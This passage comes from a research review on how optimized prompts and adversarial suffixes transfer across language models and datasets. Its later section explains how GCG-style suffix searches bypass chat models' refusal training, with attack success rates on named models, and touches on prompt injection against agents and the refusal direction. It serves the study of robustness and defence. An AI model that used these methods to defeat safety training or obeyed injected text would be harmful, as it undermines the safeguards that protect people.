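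One of their experiments resembles the retraining test used for image classifiers. It uses a public collection of 25 copies of BERT-base, trained from different random seeds. Strings searched on the other 24 copies scored 39.4% on the first, with a single string per relation. Prompts that Jiang and colleagues' method selected on the first copy itself scored 35.2%. Without a figure for strings searched directly on the first copy, it is unclear how much the transfer lowered the score. Still, strings that relied mainly on chance details of one training run would be unlikely to score this well.

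Strings made of real tokens transfer far better than continuous prompts. OptiPrompt's vectors scored 48.3% on BERT-base, but 2.3% on RoBERTa-base and 0.01% on GPT-2. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token doesn't help, because it cut accuracy to 1.2% even on BERT-base.

### A search with two models

To find strings that transfer better, Rakotonirina and colleagues divided the search between two models. The search uses gradients from one model, the generator, to shortlist tokens, then keeps the candidate that performs best on the other, the evaluator. A token therefore enters the string only if it is shortlisted using the generator and also performs well on the evaluator.

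With BERT-base as generator and T5-large as evaluator, the strings scored 44.5% on T5-large, more than T5-large's own strings, but the score on BERT-base fell from 50.1% to 41.1%. The nine RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BART models are the fairest test because they belong to neither family. The BERT–T5 strings beat BERT-base's strings on all nine and raised the average from 23.7% to 27.2%.

Other pairs of models helped little or made results worse. BERT-base with GPT-2 Medium averaged 27.0% over the 15 models, about the same as BERT-base alone. T5-large with GPT-2 Medium averaged 16.0%, less than the 18.9% for T5-large alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues recommend using the strongest model as the generator, because the evaluator can only choose among the candidates it receives.

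The researchers also looked for traits that distinguish the strings that transfer. One is the share of real English words, which was 86.0% in the BERT–T5 strings, 81.7% in BERT-base's and 99.4% in the handwritten prompts. Real words may help because models split text into tokens differently, so an invented word such as "slalomgraphers", which appears in one of BERT-base's strings, may reach another model as different fragments. But real words are not enough by themselves, since the strings from BERT-base and GPT-2 Medium had 88.6% and transferred hardly any better than BERT-base's. The BERT–T5 strings were also less similar in meaning to the handwritten prompts than BERT-base's were, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

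The other main trait is less dependence on word order, but the evidence for it is thin. After shuffling, the BERT–T5 strings kept 27.9% of their accuracy on BERT-base, while BERT-base's own strings kept 23.0%. Both sets of shuffled strings had 11.5% accuracy, so the BERT–T5 strings kept a larger share only because they started lower. The difference was clearer when the last token was deleted, which hurt BERT-base's strings much more than the BERT–T5 strings. Rakotonirina and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that any of these traits causes better transfer.

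### Gibberish that works on other models

*RLPrompt* reports much better transfer for sentiment. Its search found two-token strings for SST-2 on seven models from the RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, which split text into tokens in the same way. Strings from GPT-2 Medium averaged 82.1% there and 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, almost as much as RoBERTa-large's own (90.7%). (These figures follow the axis labels of the published chart. Its caption has source and target the other way round, which doesn't fit the text.)

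Compared with the target model's own strings, transferred strings did better from large to small in the RoBERTa results, the opposite of the paper's conclusion that strings transfer well from small models to large ones but decline sharply in the other direction. RoBERTa-large's strings fell from 90.7% to 76.8% on the much smaller DistilRoBERTa, but DistilRoBERTa's own strings scored only 78.5%, 1.7 points higher. DistilRoBERTa's strings scored 77.2% on RoBERTa-large, 13.5 points below RoBERTa-large's own. The same comparison gives mixed results for GPT-2.

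Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, also found that strings transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well in the other direction. They compared different sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, and measured how closely a garbled string reproduced the effect of an ordinary sentence.

Their main experiment used chat models. For each of 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", they searched for a garbled version that made Vicuna-7B respond as it would to the original. They then gave the garbled versions to other models, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 whether each response answered the original instruction. The top rating went to 71 strings on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

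Each of these strings replaces a single instruction, whereas an AutoPrompt string has to work on many inputs. The search for them also started from readable text, GPT-4's guess at the instruction. The garbled version of the soil example still contains "aerate soil", and a model may respond only to those words.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a search on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B to garble short passages, then asked five other models, including GPT-4o, plain questions about them. The control was the original words in random order with special characters mixed in, which was also where the search started. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

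| Passages | Original text | Searched gibberish | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| About invented things | 98 | 80 | 54 |
| Easy math problems | 88 | 54 | 27 |

Scrambled keywords account for at least half of what transferred. The search added another 26 or 27 points on models it had not used, so these strings don't depend only on quirks of Mistral and Vicuna.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined how such strings work in one model, Pythia-6.9B. They could delete tokens from 73% of the strings without changing the output. The last token was almost always essential, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the output. Of the remaining tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the output and others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace. Several of these tests gave similar results for ordinary text. Gibberish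 thus partly relies on how language models process any text, which may be why it can transfer. The researchers also say that the original aim of replacing handwritten prompts with searched ones is now somewhat obsolete, because newer models respond well to plain language.

### Tests on newer models

Transfer remains uneven on newer models, even within a family. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes using 20 prompts to search for a single suffix that steers a model towards German. The suffix found on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 95% of these prompts and 97% of 30 new ones. When moved to Llama-3.2-1B, it still worked on 95% of the original prompts. The suffix found on Gemma-2-2B worked on 90% of the original prompts and 73% of the new ones, but on only 5% of the original prompts when moved to Gemma-2-9B.

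Batorski and colleagues moved their task-irrelevant prompts from OLMo-3-7B to two smaller models and concluded that such prompts transfer poorly. When the benchmark stayed the same, most of the transferred prompts scored only slightly lower than prompts searched on the smaller model itself. On medical exam questions, the difference was about two points for both models. On grade-school math, Llama-3.2-1B also lost about two points, but Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 15, scoring 37.8% instead of 53.2%. The small losses are weak evidence of transfer, because even the prompts searched on these models did little better than standard ones.

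Readable prompts don't transfer reliably either. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that giving a model system prompts optimized for another model lowered accuracy on ANLI, an inference dataset, by an average of 1.4% and left 90.4% of individual answers the same. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the prompt the search started from.

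Results on chess puzzles were somewhat better. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 49 cases in which one model received a prompt optimized for another. Accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

A prompt optimized for one model can also sharply lower another model's score. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, the prompt optimized for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.7 to 52.3, while the prompt optimized for Gemini lowered it to 23.6. Transfer can depend as much on the source model as on the target. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as each model allowed, then tested the shortened prompts on five other models. The prompts from Gemma-2-9B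 averaged 96.7% on those models, while the one from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of them.

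## Optimized instructions on a new dataset

Most prompt searches now return readable instructions instead of strings of odd tokens. A language model writes or edits the candidates, and the search keeps those that score best on labeled examples. The chosen instruction still goes in front of every input, as AutoPrompt's strings do, but it may be hundreds of words long.

### A round of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for systems that call a language model several times. One of the paper's systems answers HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches once, summarizes what it found, and writes a second query for what is missing. The original prompt for the second query contains only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

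1. Score the original prompt on 300 validation questions, and keep the score for each question.
2. Choose a prompt to edit. GEPA keeps the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation question, drops any that another prompt dominates, and draws one at random, favoring those that lead on more questions.
3. Run the system on three training questions and record all the text it produces, along with written feedback. For HotpotQA, the feedback names the articles that the system still has to find.
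4. Give the prompt, the records and the feedback to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. Try the new prompt on the same three questions. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on all the validation questions.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best validation average.

AutoPrompt's search used labels only to compute gradients and scores. In GEPA, the model that writes the prompt also reads the training examples and the feedback on them, so it can copy from them. The model's standard instructions include a request for "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, since the system may not have that information later. The optimized HotpotQA prompt is mostly general advice, such as not to paraphrase the original question, but it also recommends the query "Madeira archipelago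 population in 2011" when the summary covers a small parish and the question concerns the wider region.

### What a readable instruction can hide

Suppose a search on customer reviews returned this instruction:

> Answer with one word, positive or negative. Most customers are satisfied, so answer negative only if the complaint is explicit. Treat any mention of a refund as negative.

Each sentence could raise accuracy on the training source and lower it elsewhere. The first fixes the answer format, so the model would get every neutral review wrong on a dataset with a neutral label. The second encodes the label balance. If the model gets 95% of positive reviews right but only 60% of negative ones, it scores 88% when 80% of the reviews are positive and 77.5% when half are. The third turns a few training cases into a rule that fails for a shop whose customers praise its quick refunds. Madras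 and colleagues' bounds would give a stronger guarantee for this text than for gibberish, but only on new reviews from the same source.

A reader can notice the suspicious sentences and test the instruction without them, but it is harder to tell which sentences matter, as Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A score from 0 to 1 rewards correct answers whose citations support them. Nearly half the text in the winning prompts was an answer key listing training questions with their answers and sources.

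The copied answer key barely helped. The new prompts raised the score by 0.090 on the 24 training questions, about the same as the gain of 0.079 on 500 test questions about other topics. One likely reason is that the agent already got 92% of the training answers right with the original prompts, so there was little left to improve. A copied key might help more on questions the agent can't answer by searching.

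The validation score had risen by 0.202, two and a half times the gain on the test set. The answer key can't explain this difference, because the validation questions, like the test questions, shared no topics with the training questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to selection on a small, noisy set. The spread of the test results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for an average gain over 24 questions. The excess of 0.123 is therefore about two standard errors, which is consistent with GEPA having picked the best of seven candidates.

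Text that looks harmless can also have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for an instruction that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The search added a few items of trivia to a plain instruction, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Few people would predict this from reading the instruction, or expect Batorski and colleagues' irrelevant prompts to raise accuracy.

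### The first tests on shifted data

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether readable instructions optimized on one dataset work as well on a second dataset as instructions optimized on the second. They used APE, an earlier method in which a language model infers candidate instructions from labeled examples, and ran the instructions on GPT-3.5. They compared 30 source and target pairs from 16 datasets, three of which are shown in the table. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for DROP, which is scored by F1 to give credit for partly correct answers.

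| Optimized on | Score there | Tested on | Score there | Target's own instructions | Handwritten, on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | Flipkart reviews | 78.4 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| SocialIQA | 75.6 | OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 80.1 | 60.0 |
| DROP, numbers | 51.9 | DROP, text spans | 20.1 | 63.1 | 37.1 |

Instructions optimized on Yelp scored 79.7% on Yelp and 78.4% on Flipkart. The Flipkart score was 6.7 points below that of instructions optimized on Flipkart and slightly below that of a simple handwritten prompt. With the two commonsense datasets, SocialIQA and OpenbookQA, the transferred instructions also scored lower than those optimized on the target dataset, but they beat the handwritten prompt by 11 points. Whether optimization failed to generalize therefore depends partly on the baseline.

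DROP is a reading comprehension dataset in which some answers are numbers and others are stretches of text. Instructions optimized on the number questions did much worse than the handwritten prompt on the text questions. Instructions optimized on the text questions scored 57.7 on the number questions, higher than the instructions optimized on those questions. The answer format probably explains the difference, since an instruction to give a number rules out most text answers, while an instruction to quote the passage still allows a number.

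Some changes of dataset made almost no difference. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, instructions optimized on MNLI scored 45.4%, and those optimized on ANLI itself scored 46.0%. On HANS, which exposes models that rely on word overlap, instructions from another dataset scored within 1.2 points of those optimized on HANS itself. Both datasets were designed to mislead trained classifiers, but they keep the task and labels of their source datasets, so an instruction that only explains the task remains valid.

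For sentiment, the instructions that worked best on a new dataset generally came from the source dataset with the most similar label balance. Instructions optimized on Amazon reviews scored 85.6% on Flipkart, as high as those optimized on Flipkart itself. But Amazon's reviews also share the most wording with Flipkart's, so either similarity could explain the score. Li and colleagues report that neither label balance nor shared wording explains the results on all their tasks.

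Their remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization, uses unlabeled examples from the target dataset. A model labels these examples using several instructions optimized on the source dataset. The method keeps the examples where enough of the instructions give the same label, then runs the search again on both datasets. The new instruction scored 80.5% on Flipkart, and a vote among several instructions scored 84.5%. But on DROP's text answers, only 3.7% of the labels that passed the agreement test were correct. If all the instructions share a bias, such as one toward numeric answers, they can agree on a wrong label.

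### Penalizing narrow rules

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that optimized instructions fail on new data when they grow long and fill up with narrow rules. For a task that involves counting objects, a broad rule would be to list the items one by one before counting them. A narrow rule would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. They define the inefficiency of a prompt $p$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot \left(1 - \bar{s}(p)\right)$$

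Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, is how relevant it is across the range of inputs. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 30, while a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 70. The ideal search would minimize the training error plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{I}(p)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

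TextReg never computes this sum, because nobody can measure the scope of a rule directly. It builds on TextGrad, in which one language model criticizes the answers and another step rewrites the prompt to meet the criticism. TextReg adds three steps:

- Before the rewrite, a language model discards criticism that concerns only style or a single case. It consults a running list of accepted rules and is more willing to accept a rule that has come up often.
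- After the rewrite, the method checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
- If either has happened, the next rewrite receives a request to shorten the prompt, broaden its rules or both. Corrections that the task needs take priority.

The penalty targets rules that fit only a few training examples, so it should catch the tomato rule but is less suited to catching an artifact that runs through the whole dataset. A dataset's label balance affects many batches, so a rule like "most customers are satisfied" could build up a high count and be mistaken for a general principle.

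The source tasks were logic puzzles about the order of three objects, puzzles that track three objects through a series of swaps, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Fu and colleagues optimized each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B answering and GPT-4o criticizing and rewriting. They then tested the puzzle prompts on five and seven objects and the math prompts on two other datasets, SVAMP and MultiArith, using Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over these four models. "Best of eight" is TextGrad with extra rewrites to choose from, so it calls GPT-4o about as often as TextReg does.

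| Test data | Plain step-by-step prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, best of eight | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | | 95.7 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the unoptimized step-by-step prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The largest losses were on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5's accuracy on MultiArith was 86.8% with TextGrad's prompts and 97.0% with the unoptimized prompt. Prompts from REVOLVE, a related optimizer, did worse than the unoptimized prompt on all six datasets with Phi-3.5. TextReg's prompts did worse than the unoptimized prompt in only two of the 24 combinations, both with Phi-3.5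 on the math datasets.

On the four puzzle sets, TextReg beat TextGrad by an average of 7.0 points, but by only 2.3 when both used the same number of calls. Much of the advantage therefore comes from extra computation. TextReg's penalty still seems to help, because a version of TextGrad that penalized only length scored lower than TextReg on all four sets. On the seven-object puzzles, with two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens while accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts ended at 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter, at 131 tokens, but scored 43.9%.

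These tests change the model as well as the dataset, since the model that answered during the search was not among the four test models. One follow-up separates the two effects. On the seven-object swap puzzles, Llama-3-8B scored 38.0% with TextGrad prompts optimized on Qwen2.5-7B and 47.6% with TextGrad prompts optimized on Llama-3-8B itself. TextReg's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 3.2. In this case, a poor fit between prompt and model explained most of the apparent overfitting to three-object puzzles.

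Among the source tasks, TextReg scored 0.7 points lower than TextGrad on the ordering puzzles and 3.8 lower on the swaps, but 0.6 higher on GSM8K. Its lead over TextGrad on the four puzzle sets was smaller with a stronger model, at 1.0 to 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-32B.

### Optimizing for the worst case

Another approach is to change what the search maximizes. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, replaces average accuracy on the available examples with the lowest average accuracy over a set of similar distributions:

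$$\max_{v} \; \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(D)} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim Q}\left[h(f([v; X]), Y)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the instruction, $X$ an input, $Y$ the right answer and $f$ the model. The score $h$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The set $\mathcal{U}(D)$ contains every distribution $Q$ within a chosen distance of the original distribution $D$, and $\inf$ gives the instruction's worst performance over these distributions.

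This objective can penalize the invented review instruction, which scores 88% when 80% of the reviews are positive. If the distance is KL divergence with a limit of 0.1, the set includes mixes with as few as about 60% positive reviews, where the instruction scores 81%. An instruction that gets 85% of both classes right scores lower on the original data but higher in the worst case, so the search would select it instead. The limit would have to be about 0.22 for the set to include an even split.

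The objective does not protect against shifts outside the set. With KL divergence in its usual form, $Q$ can change how often the examples in $D$ occur but can't introduce inputs that never occur in $D$. A search on number questions would therefore still not select for instructions that handle text answers, nor would a search on two labels select for instructions that handle a third.

The experiments cover an even narrower kind of shift. The search works on two tasks at a time and considers the worst case over how those tasks are weighted. (Li describes the set of allowed weights as a KL ball in one place and a Wasserstein ball in another, but with only two tasks, either one can only shift weight between them.) This guards against neglecting the harder task, but not against new kinds of text within a task.

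The paper reports inconsistent gains. In its summary, accuracy at rewriting informal text in a formal style is 61.3% for InstructZero, the method it extends, and 85 to 90% for the robust version. In the full results, the scores for the same task are 63% and 68%. Average accuracy over all 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks improving and six getting worse. Most of the baseline scores are missing from the comparison tables for the tests on shifted data. The objective is sound for the shifts it covers, but these results are weak evidence that it produces instructions that generalize to new datasets.

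*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani et al., 2026) addresses a different shift, the rewording of the prompt. Its search gives equal weight to accuracy and to how rarely the model's answers change when a language model paraphrases the prompt. This made answers about medical records more stable, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. The records stay the same, so a prompt could become very stable while still relying on an artifact in them.

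### Where optimized instructions do carry over

Agrawal and colleagues provide the best evidence for transfer to another model. They optimized prompts on the small Qwen3-8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The table gives GPT-4.1 Mini's test scores.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | Optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini | Optimized on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 38.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
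| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from a second model) | 78.6 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| IFBench (following format constraints) | 47.8 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 59.3 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 64.1 | 59.3 |

The average gain was 9.0 points with the imported prompts and 12.2 with the native ones. Most of the imported gain came from the first three benchmarks, where the model is one part of a larger system and the original prompt gives little information about the model's role. An instruction describing the purpose of the second search should help any model that can follow it. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the imported prompts gained at most a third as much as the native ones, though AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so its figures are rough.

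IFBench also tests prompts on new data, because its 58 kinds of constraint don't appear in training. GEPA raised scores there by 4.9 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and 1.7 on Qwen3-8B. A GEPA variant that merges parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2, although it raised that model's average over the six benchmarks by seven points.

Lumer and colleagues tested optimized instructions on new topics within one task, keeping the documents and scoring the same throughout. All three full runs improved test-set scores, by between 0.079 and 0.130. The useful rules were to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim and check that the cited page supports it. When they removed the answer key and kept these rules, 0.047 of a 0.083 gain remained, but with 100 test questions, neither the part that remained nor the part that was lost was clearly different from zero. Another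 rule, to cite only pages in the fixed collection, would be wrong for an agent that searches the open web.

The form of the feedback may matter too. In a smaller experiment with two runs per setting, detailed feedback on each aspect of the citations raised the test score by 0.075. When the optimizer received only an overall score, which doesn't identify what went wrong, the test score fell by 0.021, even though the validation score had risen.

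Many results also get worse even when the average improves. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, results improved on 287 test questions and got worse on 147. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked individual answers on five benchmarks and found that, in five of nine setups, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net difference. An optimized instruction that generalizes on average may still fail on a particular kind of input.

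It would help to know in advance which edits will carry over. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analyzed about 20,000 comparisons of successive prompts from three optimizers, including GEPA and TextGrad, to look for links between changes in 12 prompt features and accuracy on five types of task. Of 60 tests, 11 were significant before correction for the number of tests, compared with about three expected by chance, but only two remained significant afterward. Both involved tasks that require working through a sequence, where irrelevant detail was associated with lower accuracy and advice to monitor one's own reasoning with higher accuracy. On commonsense questions, irrelevant detail was associated with slightly higher accuracy, but not significantly so after correction. Gong and Wen conclude that failures of optimization follow systematic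 patterns. The excess of significant results supports this, but very few of those patterns have been reliably identified so far.

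## Adversarial suffixes on new requests and new chat models

Attack research still relies on token-swapping searches. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted AutoPrompt's search to get around the training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. The search looks for an adversarial suffix to add to the request, and scores each candidate by how probable it makes a reply that opens by agreeing to help. Zou and colleagues reported that one suffix could work on many requests and on models not used in the search. Later work supports the claim about requests, at least for models that are easy to attack, but supports much less of the claim about other models.

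### New models

Zou and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on Vicuna, an open chat model, and for one suffix they also used Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No suffix | Best of three suffixes | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
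| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The suffixes had a large effect on every model except Claude 2. As a control, the researchers asked the models to begin their replies by agreeing. This worked on 5.7% of requests for GPT-3.5, 13.1% for GPT-4, and none for the other three models.

The last column overstates what a single suffix can do, because it counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Since $1 - (1 - 0.054)^8 \approx 0.36$, the table's 36.1% is possible even if only about 5% of individual replies were harmful.

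Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Shared training data also explained why "nobody" fooled every model trained on SNLI.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models. (Their 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" means working on every model.) They ran the search three times on each of three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured the success rate with the suffix minus the success rate without it, and set negative differences to zero. The subtraction accounts for models that comply without a suffix, such as Koala-7B, which gave harmful answers to 32% of the plain requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection. Meade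 and colleagues tested on the same 25 requests that the search had used, so only the model changed.

The outcome depended largely on how developers had trained the target model. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers. The other seven had learned only from example answers. For three of the preference-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β, the mean difference was zero. Negative differences count as zero, so none of the suffixes helped on these models. This rules out strong transfer but not occasional success, because a suffix that works 5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing on all 25 requests. Some suffixes transferred to models without preference training, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, though not to OpenChat-3.5.

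A suffix can fail on a new model because the suffix is too narrow or because the model is hard to attack. Even suffixes searched on Llama2-13B itself raised the success rate by only 4 points on average, so a suffix from another model was unlikely to do much. An experiment by Meade and colleagues suggests that a model's training affects how hard it is to attack. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B on answers from the finished chat model. Without a suffix, this copy was almost as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0.0% for the original. Yet suffixes that worked on the copy were quick to find, while finding them for the original was very difficult. Both models started from the same base, so the difference comes from the later training. Preference training is the obvious candidate, although the developers of Llama 2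 may have done other things that the copy did not inherit.

Meade and colleagues don't dispute the original measurements. Using the original scoring method, they closely matched the results on Vicuna-7B and the transfer to several open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little to GPT-4. They give results on closed models little weight because companies may have patched the models against known suffixes and don't disclose the filters and instructions around them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that success on GPT models had fallen to about 5% by June 2024, after the release of a public collection of attacks, probably because of patches.

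Transfer between model families is also weak in more recent measurements. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies a related attack, which hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Suffixes found on Qwen3-4B worked roughly 22 to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but mostly failed on models from other families. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes optimized for a single task worked 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%. The test used only 20 tasks, and the attack had already succeeded on all of them against Qwen3-4B, so the rates over all tasks would probably be lower. All these models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

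Reported success rates also depend on how replies are scored. Zou and colleagues' method counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of scoring consistently gives higher success rates than having GPT-4o judge what the replies say. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models given a searched suffix stopped refusing, but wrote about Marvel characters or fitness tips instead of answering the request. A list of refusal phrases would score such replies as successes.

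### New requests

Suffixes carry over much better to new requests on the same model. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using 25 requests and tested them on 100 others from the same collection. On Vicuna-7B, the suffixes worked on 100% of the requests used in the search and 98% of the new ones. On Llama2-7B, the rates were 88% and 84%. AutoPrompt's original search was much less effective on Llama2-7B, but its success rate also fell only slightly on new requests, from 36% to 35%.

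AdvBench is narrow, however. Meade and colleagues point out that 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb", so some of the "new" requests were probably close to old ones. They used a more varied subset, and searched on 25 requests and tested on 25 others. They also tested on four other collections, which cover hate speech, controversial topics, ten kinds of malicious intent, and questions from a public dataset of conversations.

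On four models aligned only by fine-tuning, the suffixes raised the success rate by more on the 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also transferred well to three of the other collections, but their effect was clearly weaker on Q-Harm, the set of questions from conversations. This may be partly because Q-Harm includes harmless questions. One of the three examples that Meade and colleagues print asks which country the Dutch live in, and a suffix can't make the answer harmful. They also note that the requests in all these collections have similar lengths, so longer requests remain untested.

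Two 2026 papers also found that suffixes can work on requests not used in the search. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports a mean harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) for Llama-3.1-8B of 0.286 on the 25 requests used in the search and 0.281 on held-out ones. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes that were each found for a single request succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with other requests on a Mistral model. Mistral models refuse less often than most models, so some of these attempts might have succeeded without a suffix.

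This is broad generalization from very little data. For a string of typical length and 25 examples, the union bound guarantees nothing, yet the gap in these experiments was a few points at most. One reason is that a suffix only has to push every request toward the same outcome, as "nobody" pushed every hypothesis toward contradiction. That is easier than making the model's output depend on the review, as AutoPrompt's string has to do. If a model also refuses all harmful requests through much the same internal process, a few requests are enough to find out whether a suffix disrupts it. The success of suffixes on new requests is therefore weak evidence that strings that have to separate classes also generalize.

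A suffix can still overfit. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes that best fitted their own request worked on other requests 46.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those that fitted it poorly. The researchers suspect that the closely fitted suffixes depend on the wording of the source request, but they compared existing suffixes, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. During one search, success on models outside the search rose and then fell, while the score on the source models kept improving.

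### A shared refusal mechanism

Earlier research found a "refusal direction" in several chat models. It is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the vector of activations at the last token of a request, at a chosen layer, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often, so this one direction affects refusals on many topics.

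Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked whether the refusal direction predicts which suffixes work on which requests. They used 100 harmful requests and four models, with 10,000 suffixes for each of the two smaller models and 100 for each of the two larger ones. For each request-suffix pair, they measured how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the activations in the opposite direction, and how far it moves them at right angles to the refusal direction. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict success from these three measures. The coefficients below give the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

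| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request activates refusal | −1.43 | −0.30 | −1.37 | −0.22 |
| Suffix pushes against refusal | 2.46 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Suffix moves at right angles | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

A push one standard deviation stronger than average multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.88} \approx 2.4$ on Llama-3.2-1B. Every coefficient except the −0.22 is statistically significant, but the tests overstate the evidence because the 800,000 pairs for each small model reuse the same 10,000 suffixes. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix found for one would work on the other, which fits a mechanism shared across topics. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

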